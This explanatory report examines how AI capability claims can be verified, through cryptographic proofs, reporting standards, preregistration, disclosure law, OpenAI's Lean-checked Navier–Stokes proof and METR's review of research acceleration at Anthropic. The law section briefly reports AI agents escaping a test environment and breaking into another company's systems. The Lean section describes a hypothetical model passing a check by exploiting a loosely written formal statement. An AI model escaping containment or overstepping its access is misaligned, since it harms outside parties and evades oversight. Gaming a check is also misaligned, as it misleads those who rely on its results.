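The main obstacle is cost, because proving that a program ran correctly takes far more computation than running it. A model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion operations for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If it writes 5,000 tokens for each of the 200 programs, the test takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The extra computation needed for a proof varies widely with the method, but if a proof took 10,000 times as much computation as the test, a $100 test would cost about $1 million to prove.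 Tests in which the model uses many tools are even harder to prove, since the proof would have to cover the tools or leave part of the test unproved.

Halden could reduce the work by committing to all 200 answers and proving only a random sample. If its staff had written 30 of the answers by hand, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of those about 97% of the time. Someone other than Halden would have to choose the sample.

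### Tests in attested hardware

Specialised hardware offers a cheaper method. Some processors can run a program in a protected area designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or changing it. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key the manufacturer built in. Outsiders can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to check which program the processor loaded.

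To test Rook this way, Halden would supply the encrypted weights and an outside tester would supply the secret questions. Both would agree on the harness in advance. Only the score and the attestation would leave the protected area, so neither side would see what the other supplied. Because the model runs much as it normally would, this method usually adds little computation compared with a zero-knowledge proof. Most of the work is in setting up the test, especially if the model needs many processors at once.

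The guarantee depends on the manufacturer being trustworthy and on nobody having extracted the secret key. Researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protections. Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine, which a developer has in its own data centre, so a neutral site would be safer. The harness must also block outside connections, or a person or another model could supply the answers.

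An attestation covers only the run the developer chose to report. It doesn't reveal earlier runs with worse scores, which reviewers bound by confidentiality could ask to see.

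## What must AI developers report, and what do they report in practice?

For most capability results, readers have no hash or attestation to check and must rely on the developer's written account of the test. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined how much of such accounts an outsider can confirm. It scored 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers on six fields, using only the information released alongside each claim, and found 21% directly verifiable.

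The most common failures were ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test and a lack of access to the material needed to check it. Halden, the invented developer, could fail in all three ways if it claimed that "Rook fixes most software faults" without defining a fix, reported a score of 90% without giving the number of tries, and ran the test on private code that nobody outside could examine. It could correct the first two with a few extra sentences, but to correct the third it would have to share the test with someone outside the company.

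The sample is only 61 claims, so 21% is about 13 claims. Even if Chaudhury had drawn the claims at random, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 13% to 33%. Claims from the same document also tend to share faults, which makes the estimate even less certain. The audit measured whether readers could check a claim, not whether it was true.

A larger audit found a somewhat higher share of well-supported claims, though the two audits used different scales and different kinds of documents, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from 68 model cards (short documents that accompany a model) and 24 reports by HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. It found that 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% had no support, and the rest fell in between. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and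 28.1% had no support.

### What three model reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) looks more closely at reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compares each chemical or biological benchmark in the reports with STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers judged every criterion separately, then all three settled the disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

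The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report's best result was 11 of 23, and the Gemini report's was 5 of 19. Developers could improve a good deal by copying one another, because 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one report or another.

No report met the other seven. None included a sample question, a full account of how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or a statement of what result would have overturned the conclusion.

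Some of the omissions could change a reader's view of a model. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well models find problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point gain that OpenAI's readers did not see. OpenAI could not have followed the recommendation, because SecureBio had not yet published it.

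Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three. However, the experts took a harder format of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison favoured the model. Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall or planning. One redacted question would have helped them judge this without exposing the rest.

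All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the reports they judged came out before it existed. They chose companies that already published an unusual amount of detail, so their findings probably describe the better reports of early 2025. Later reports may have improved.

### What the proposed standards would require

STREAM asks developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, what would falsify their conclusion, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. Suppose a developer concludes that a model cannot help a novice grow a virus because it scored 40% on a biology test. If the developer would have concluded the same at 80%, the score did not affect the conclusion, but readers can detect this only if the developer has named a threshold.

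McCaslin and colleagues also ask how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should give it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the report. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a bad test clearly.

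*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a registration procedure with six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The evaluator files the plan at the end of the third phase, before collecting the main data. At the end of the sixth, the evaluator files a final report that explains every departure from the plan. The evaluator can make the plan public or show it only to a review board or another trusted party.

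Carro and colleagues applied the procedure retrospectively to five existing studies and also to one hypothetical case. The exercise shows that the procedure suits many kinds of test, but not that it prevents selective reporting.

Registration matters because small choices can reverse a result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, simulated an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by choosing one combination. Researchers using Vaccaro's template therefore state the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the limits on retries, and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. The template is meant for experiments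 on how AI systems behave, but capability tests involve most of the same choices.

Neither proposal fully prevents a developer from running the test first and registering it afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a test for models that have not been released yet. The researchers first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they filed a plan that fixed the data, the settings, the rules for excluding answers and the kinds of future model that would qualify. They then ran the test on the six qualifying models that companies released later. This works well for outsiders, who cannot test a model before its release, but a developer may have been running the same model internally for months and could have tested it before registering.

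Evaluation Cards organise results that are already public. Reuel and colleagues designed them to trace each score to the exact part of a benchmark and the scoring rule behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH actually refers to one part of a version called MATH-500. The cards also flag unreported settings and show whether the developer or an outsider reported the score.

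Reuel and colleagues compared test results that both a developer and an outsider had reported. The outsiders had reported 16.6% of the basic details needed to repeat the test, and the developers had reported none.

Governments have so far offered mostly voluntary guidance on testing methods. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, announced a draft called AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments on it until 31 March. The draft covers how to set objectives, choose and run benchmarks, and analyse and report the results. According to a project page on the funding site Manifund, it compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. The page's author is developing a tool for that purpose and so has an interest in the comparison.

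In July an international network of government institutes published its own best practices for automated tests (NAAIMES, 2026). The document does not cover how to interpret results or how to test agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools. Many of its practices also apply to agents, but developers' most striking claims often concern agents and the interpretation of results.

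### A registered test from plan to report

Suppose Halden wants to claim that Rook can repair at least 70% of a certain kind of software fault on the first try. An outside tester collects 300 faulty programs that Halden has never seen and files a test plan in a public registry before running any tests. The table compares the plan with the final report.

| | Plan | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One version of Rook, identified by a hash of its weights | Same version |
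| Earlier trials | 14 prompts tried on 50 other programs; best one chosen | Same prompt |
| Conditions | One try per program, two hours, no human help | A server fault interrupted 12 tries |
| Unfinished tries | Count as failures | Counted as failures, then rerun as an extra analysis |
| Condition for making the claim | The 95% confidence interval lies wholly above 70% | Not met |
| Planned result | | 219 of 300 (73%); interval 68% to 78% |
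| Result with reruns | | 228 of 300 (76%); interval 71% to 81% |

Rook repaired nine of the 12 interrupted programs when the tester ran them again. Rerunning them was reasonable, because a server fault isn't evidence about Rook's ability. But whether Halden can make its claim depends on the reruns. A plan lets readers see this, whereas without one Halden could have announced 76% and never mentioned the reruns. Readers can then ask for the server logs to check that the fault was real and that the tester reran all 12 programs, not just the ones likely to succeed.

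The report should give 73% first and label 76% as an unplanned result. If Halden still wants to make the claim, it can register a second test on new programs, with a rule for server faults. A larger sample would also help, because a score of 73% on 1,000 programs would have an interval of about 70.2% to 75.8%, just enough to meet the condition.

The tester needed new programs because Halden had tried 14 prompts on the 50 practice programs and picked the best one, which probably inflated its score on those programs.

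### What the law requires

AI developers do not have to register capability tests under any rule like those for clinical trials. The main AI laws focus on severe risks, so they apply to a capability result only when it is relevant to such a risk.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires the most from companies with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these companies releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

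When a developer uses a model only internally, it sends summaries of the model's risks to the state's emergency services office, and the public doesn't see them. Under SB 53, a developer can therefore announce that a secret model has solved a famous problem or doubled its researchers' output without giving the public any evidence.

The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which can reveal what a model can do. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that this duty is narrow. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI platform. The breach did not trigger a mandatory report, because the law defines critical incidents in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

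New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach, in which developers publish safety documents and report confidentially to the state, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Goyal and colleagues note that some proposals in Congress would require audits of companies developing the most advanced models.

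Under the European Union's AI Act, developers give more detail to the regulator than to the public. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. For models that pose "systemic risk", a category that generally begins at 10²⁵ training operations, the documentation must include test methods and results. Developers that sign the code of practice accompanying the Act must also send the AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it. They must publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

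The Act is less clear about unreleased models. Most duties begin when a developer places a model on the EU market. The preamble exempts some models used purely for internal processes, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Developers must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission may know that a powerful model exists before the public does, without yet having any test results.

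When a law requires disclosure, someone still has to check that the disclosure is accurate. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which examines rules about training data, concludes that privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the AI expertise to investigate complaints about misleading disclosures. Checking capability results would require at least as much expertise, as well as access to the model.

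Voluntary arrangements can be even less transparent. In August 2026 the Trump administration told several companies that it would not publish its framework for voluntary government reviews of advanced models, according to people who spoke to Semafor. If a company says its model passed such a review, outsiders have no published criteria for interpreting that claim. The later White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors is also voluntary.

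### Liability for false claims

General laws against deception cover some of the capability claims that AI laws leave out. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. In April 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests had found an accuracy of only 53% on general text, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

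The FTC said that Workado's tool used a model trained to classify academic writing, although the company had advertised the tool for a much wider range of text. The advertising therefore overstated the tool's range as well as giving an unsupported number. The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from claiming that its detection products are effective unless it has competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep.

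FTC advertising cases are of limited use to an outsider judging a new claim. The developer must have evidence for what it advertises but doesn't have to publish it, and the FTC usually acts long after the advertisement appears. An announcement about a model that nobody can buy may not count as advertising.

Investors have separate protection against misleading claims. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking restaurant orders. According to the SEC, Presto had not disclosed that another company supplied the technology in the early versions, which is a fault in attribution. The SEC also said Presto had claimed that its own later version removed the need for human order-takers, when most orders still required human help. That is a fault in reporting the conditions under which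 the system worked.

Companies that sell shares to the public face a stricter rule. If the registration statement for the sale contains a materially false claim, investors can generally sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The rule would apply to any factual claim about Claude's abilities in the prospectus for the share sale that Anthropic was preparing in November 2026.

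The new disclosure laws may make such lawsuits easier to bring. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) warn companies that the records they produce for the states can be compared with what they tell investors, customers and the public. If Halden told investors that Rook works without supervision, but wrote in a safety report that engineers had to correct it every hour, a court could compare the two statements, and an outsider can do the same without going to court.

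Liability also affects how companies phrase their claims. US courts often treat vague praise as "puffery", meaning a claim no reasonable person would rely on. "Rook works at the level of a senior engineer" would therefore be harder to challenge in court than "Rook repaired 180 of 200 programs at the first try, without human help". The precise claim deserves somewhat more trust because Halden would face more legal risk if it were false.

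## What does a checkable output show about a secret model?

Some capability results come with an output that outsiders can check, even if the developer never releases the model. A mathematical proof is the clearest example, because it is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 shows how much an output can reveal about a secret model, and what readers still have to trust the developer about.

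### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids such as water and air. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can blow up, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for an answer. The official description sets out four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would count as an answer. Under A and B, the flow always stays smooth if no outside force acts on the fluid, while under C and D, a smooth flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it.

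On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems, and it set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. OpenAI says a group of about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model proved statement C on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

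Stan noted that OpenAI held its press call on 8 September before it had published the proof. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026), a mathematician's critical essay on the affair, reports that OpenAI released a 166-page written proof and 616,000 lines of Lean code later that day. Anyone with a suitable computer could then check the central claim.

### What Lean guarantees

A written proof leaves out steps that a specialist can fill in, and those missing steps can contain mistakes. In a formal proof, every step must follow from earlier results, definitions or a few basic axioms. A small program at the core of Lean checks each step and rejects the proof if one fails. A model may write thousands of bad proofs before it finds a good one, but only the good one will pass. Readers therefore don't have to trust the model or its developer, or even understand the argument, but they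 do have to trust the core program. They can also run a separate checker written by somebody else.

Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement as written. Suppose a model tries to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Its formal statement is that, for any number n, there are primes p and q larger than n that differ by at most 2. The statement doesn't require p and q to be different, so the proof can use the same prime for both. The model then has to prove only that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved more than 2,000 years ago. Lean would accept the proof, but the twin prime problem would still be open.

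OpenAI's theorem takes only a few lines to state, but those lines depend on definitions elsewhere in the code. One defines a smooth solution that lasts for all time, and the theorem is that no such solution exists for a certain force. If the definition were so strict that nothing could satisfy it, the theorem would be trivially true. Somebody who knows both Lean and fluid equations therefore has to check the statement and its definitions, but this takes far less reading than the whole proof.

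People must also check that the proof has no deliberate gaps. Lean has a keyword, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, so that mathematicians can work on one part and leave another for later. The file still compiles, with a warning. An author can also add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. If the new axiom is the theorem itself, the proof takes one line. Both problems are easy to detect, because a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including the one that "sorry" adds, and most mathematics in Lean uses the same three axioms.

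A proof can also depend on a calculation outside Lean. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic claimed a proof of blow-up with no outside force. Five days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof needs, according to the notes with their code. Until they do, outsiders can check only part of the argument.

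### Whether the written proof matches

A valid Lean proof doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. That factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 it equals −1, while the original expression equals 1. The chatbot replaced it with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof of the claim.

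Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's release. One result in the written proof limits the size of a function and its derivatives using four extra derivatives of the function it came from. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, which makes it weaker. Another estimate differs in the code and rests on a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

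The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a blow-up is possible. It matters more to a mathematician who wants to use an intermediate result from the 166 pages, because Lean may have checked a different one.

With a later claim, OpenAI did the reverse, releasing the code without the written argument. On 26 October it announced a proof of the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the Clay problems, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the formal statement matched the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee published about a million lines of code, but the 1,147-page written proof remained secret. The physicists said they did not claim to fully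 understand the proof, but they didn't need to in order to compare the statement with the problem. Outsiders can now repeat that comparison without relying on a committee that OpenAI chose.

### What mathematicians have concluded

Specialists have largely accepted the Navier–Stokes theorem, though they are still working through the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) quotes Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official problem description, as "thrilled that the problem was solved". Anders Hansen, one of the three who found the mismatches, told Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution. His view carries some weight because he had looked for faults in the release. But as of Gamburd's September essay, nobody had publicly claimed to have read all 166 pages, and mathematicians were still trying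 to follow the argument in early November.

The Clay Institute has not awarded the prize. Gamburd reports that within a week of the announcement, the institute said the problem had "apparently been settled". TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* says the institute's rules require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day OpenAI released it, the institute could not have considered an award before September 2028.

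OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web took this as a sign that the company doubted whether the result met the official criteria, because the fluid in the proof has a force acting on it. The decision is weak evidence of doubt, since statement C allows a smooth force and the company might have other reasons not to claim the prize.

The force does affect how significant the result is. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts leave the force out of the equations because they had assumed it made no difference to whether a blow-up occurs. The proof depends on the force, and nobody knew whether the method could work without it. OpenAI has therefore solved the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, but perhaps not as many mathematicians understood it. Buckmaster and Alpöge's November paper would answer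 the version without a force, but no outsider had reported checking it by 25 November.

### What a valid proof leaves open

If the formal statement is right, the Lean proof settles correctness, but the other parts of the claim need different evidence.

The evidence that an AI system produced the proof is fairly good, although none of it comes from Lean. Specialists had failed to solve the problem for decades, so it is hard to believe that OpenAI's staff had a finished solution to pass off as the model's. Buckmaster, who had reasons to challenge OpenAI, disputed where the ideas came from but not whether a model had produced the proof. That same week, he and Alpöge published related results they had obtained with other models.

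Readers know less about the conditions, and nearly all of what they know comes from OpenAI. Its staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When a smaller group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, staff moved agents from the other Clay problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Dan Roberts of OpenAI compared the staff's role to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", as Gamburd quotes from the New York Times. Partway through, staff switched to a newer version of the model.

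This help may have included no mathematics, but it means the agents did not work alone from a single prompt. It is unclear how much the staff's choices contributed. Giving the same model the same problem without later guidance would test this, but only OpenAI has the model, and the test would be expensive.

If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of continuous work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimated on his weblog that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote in the whole effort would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of those tokens, or $6.5 million at the same price. The internal model may cost more or less to run, but this estimate is similar to Bubeck's. A customer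 who spent a few hundred dollars on the same model would probably not get similar results.

### Whose ideas were they?

The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, including decades of published research. The most important work was by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. They had built blow-ups by combining an infinite series of well-behaved flows, but the force they needed was not smooth enough to meet the Clay Institute's conditions. Quanta Magazine describes the remaining task as finding a similar construction with a smooth force. A more precise capability claim is therefore that the model completed an approach that people had developed but had not yet found a way to finish.

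Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent about a year on related problems with the help of AI models, and by 22 August they had a Lean-checked proof of a blow-up in the Euler equations with a force. In a statement posted just before midnight on 7 September, Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI had sent its first prompt after information about their unpublished work reached the company. The two had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. When Buckmaster asked whether the model had access to those sessions or had trained on them, OpenAI told him it did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he wrote, got no answer. He also alleged that OpenAI offered to let him write the paper on its result but wanted to leave out Alpöge, who works for a competitor.

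OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort and says it realised only later that the rumour concerned these two mathematicians. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the mathematicians' work before it was public, or used any specific user data. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its Euler result involves no force. OpenAI says it offered the pair a joint announcement and a look at all its prompts, and it recognises that they were first to solve the Euler problem with a force.

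In both accounts, the rumour came before OpenAI's effort, but neither establishes whether the rumour included the method or whether the drafts affected the model's training. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI concentrated on the force after hearing about his work. OpenAI says it assigned agents to all four statements. Both could be true if OpenAI began broadly and narrowed its effort later, and dated prompts and logs would show when it did so. The effect of the drafts on training is harder to establish, because even a complete record of the training data might not show what the model had learned from a particular draft.

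A rumour alone may have helped too. Willison compares this to computer security, where attackers who hear that a program has a flaw can set AI agents to find it. Similarly, a team that believes a famous problem has just been solved has more reason to spend millions of dollars on it.

### Failed attempts and the 722 manuscripts

Terence Tao has complained that AI companies rarely disclose failed approaches. His complaint applies both to the dead ends in this proof and to the problems the model did not solve. OpenAI disclosed that it had tried all the open Clay problems and "a few other high-impact problems", but it didn't name the others or report how far the agents had got on the remaining Clay problems before it moved them. The agents' 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes include the approaches that failed. Publishing even a summary of those failures would help outsiders judge how reliable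 the model is.

A successful output shows that a system can do something at least once. One confirmed example is enough for a government that wants to know whether any AI system can find a dangerous flaw. But a company deciding whether to rely on a model needs to know how often it succeeds and at what cost, which even a long list of successes doesn't show.

*Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), which OpenAI published on 6 October, released 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. Even if all 722 results are correct, the manuscripts alone don't show the model's success rate, which would be 72% if it tried 1,000 problems but under 4% if it tried 20,000.

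A specialist who read one manuscript a week would need about 14 years to read all 722. For a manuscript with a Lean proof, a reader can start with the formal statement, which may take only hours. For the rest, specialists could check a random sample, which someone other than OpenAI should choose. If they found serious errors in 5 of 50, the share of these remaining manuscripts with such errors would probably be between about 3% and 22%.

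OpenAI's own mathematical advisory panel has asked for some of the missing information. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the panel wants AI companies to publish results in scientific repositories with Lean proofs, explain how they selected the tasks, and fund experts to analyse the results. The panel also advised against giving chosen individuals early access, partly because a company can benefit from the reputations of the people it picks.

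### First Proof

Outsiders can learn more about a capability than a single output reveals if they choose the problems. In February, eleven mathematicians, including Mohammed Abouzaid, Martin Hairer and Lauren Williams, published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (2026). They had solved all ten but had not published the answers. They posted the answers in encrypted form, which works much like a commitment, and revealed them about a week later, after AI systems had had time to try the questions.

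This design avoids several of the doubts raised by the Navier–Stokes proof. The models could not have memorised the answers, and the developers could not pick the questions that suited them. Everyone also knew there were ten questions, so if a system solved four, they could tell that it had not solved the other six.

The exercise had less control over how the models were run. Developers used their own computers, so nobody outside could see how many attempts they made or how much their staff helped. OpenAI, which tried an unreleased model, acknowledged that for some questions its staff had chosen the best of several attempts. Ten questions also give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that solves five could have a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Most of the answers were written proofs, so specialists had to read them, and specialists sometimes disagree about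 whether a gap in a proof matters.

A stricter test could set the budget and the number of attempts in advance and have an observer watch the runs. The developer could still keep the model secret, since the observer would need to see only the inputs and outputs.

### Which outputs are cheap to check?

Few fields have a checker as strict as Lean. The table compares what an outsider must do to check different kinds of result.

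| Result | How to check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run Lean and compare the statement with the problem | The comparison needs a specialist |
| Computer program | Run it on tests | Tests can miss faults or reject good code |
| Software flaw | Reproduce the fault | Judging how dangerous it is takes longer |
| Forecast | Wait for the event | One forecast shows little |
| Research speed | Compare the same work with and without AI | Nobody can observe both for one project |
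| Biological finding | Repeat the experiment | Time, materials and natural variation |

With proofs, programs and software flaws, finding the answer is usually much harder than checking it. A maintainer can often reproduce a crash in minutes even if the flaw behind it went unnoticed for 27 years, as one in OpenBSD did.

Forecasts are easy to score, but collecting enough results to judge a model can take a long time. A tester would need roughly 180 independent yes-or-no questions to distinguish reliably between a model that answers 70% correctly and one that answers 60% correctly. If each question concerned events a year away, the model would probably be out of date before the outcomes were known.

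A claim that AI has doubled the speed of research has no single output to check. Outsiders can read the finished research, but they can't see how long it would have taken without AI. The best evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigns similar tasks to people with and without the model. If the model is secret, only its developer can arrange that experiment.

In biology, a model's proposal for a drug or laboratory method may convince specialists and still fail in the laboratory. Published experiments can be hard to repeat even with the original paper, as a project to repeat cancer experiments found. If the experiment could help someone make a weapon, testers may have to use a harmless substitute, which leaves some doubt about whether the result would hold for the dangerous material.

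Developers also train models on tasks whose answers a program can check, because the program can reward correct answers automatically and cheaply. Gamburd gives this as one reason AI companies have concentrated on mathematics. The results that outsiders can verify most easily therefore tend to come from fields where models have had the most suitable training. A valid proof of a famous theorem is good evidence of a model's mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence that it can run a laboratory or predict an election.

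## What can reviewers establish when a developer lets them inside?

When a company claims that AI has sped up its research, outsiders have no proof or program to check. The evidence is in internal test scores, computing records and the experience of staff, so outsiders need access to the company to examine it. In a deep-access review, a developer gives outsiders access to its internal data, unreleased models or staff, and they publish their conclusions. The reviewers usually have to keep some of the evidence secret, so readers learn less than they did.

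On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of this kind, on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR called its access to the company's internal data unprecedented.

### METR's estimate

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews. They also examined benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, staff numbers and records of how employees used AI. According to The Indian Express, the data covered three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Reviewers who saw only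 released models would have missed the most recent progress.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

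The interval covers statistical error but not METR's choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the finding depends partly on METR's reasons for preferring its main analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

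The estimate also depends on the earlier period as much as on the recent one, because it divides the recent rate of progress by the earlier rate. Suppose a company's score rose by 28 points in the past year and by 14 points a year before that, so its rate of progress doubled. If the earlier years were unusually slow and the normal rate was 18 points a year, the company is moving only about 1.6 times as fast as normal. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

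METR based its overall judgement on the interviews and other evidence as well as the index. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed among themselves, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They also limited the conclusion to well-specified tasks, where success is easy to define. METR was unsure how far the acceleration extends to work that is hard to score, where Anthropic's models may be improving more slowly.

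### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, AI adds 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI the company would still be moving 1.2 times as fast as before. At the same percentage, AI adds only 0.24 times the old pace if the true acceleration is 1.3, and 1.6 times if it is 3. METR stresses that the 80% is itself very uncertain.

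The reviewers reached this figure partly because they are confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. More computing power is the obvious alternative explanation, and outsiders cannot see how much a company uses. Other causes, such as better ideas or more staff, remain possible, and METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

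Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the company's most capable internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, about twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's speed.

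Both figures could be right because, as Kwa pointed out about coding, speeding up one part of the work speeds up the whole by much less. But people are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers estimated that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. The result still shows how far people's impressions can be from the measured effect, although those tools are long out of date and it doesn't show what AI does for programmers now.

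METR learned some things from interviews that it could not have learned from the scores. Staff said that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and was not yet making important contributions on its own, though METR saw signs that this might soon change. If researchers must still direct every project, they may become the bottleneck. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information.

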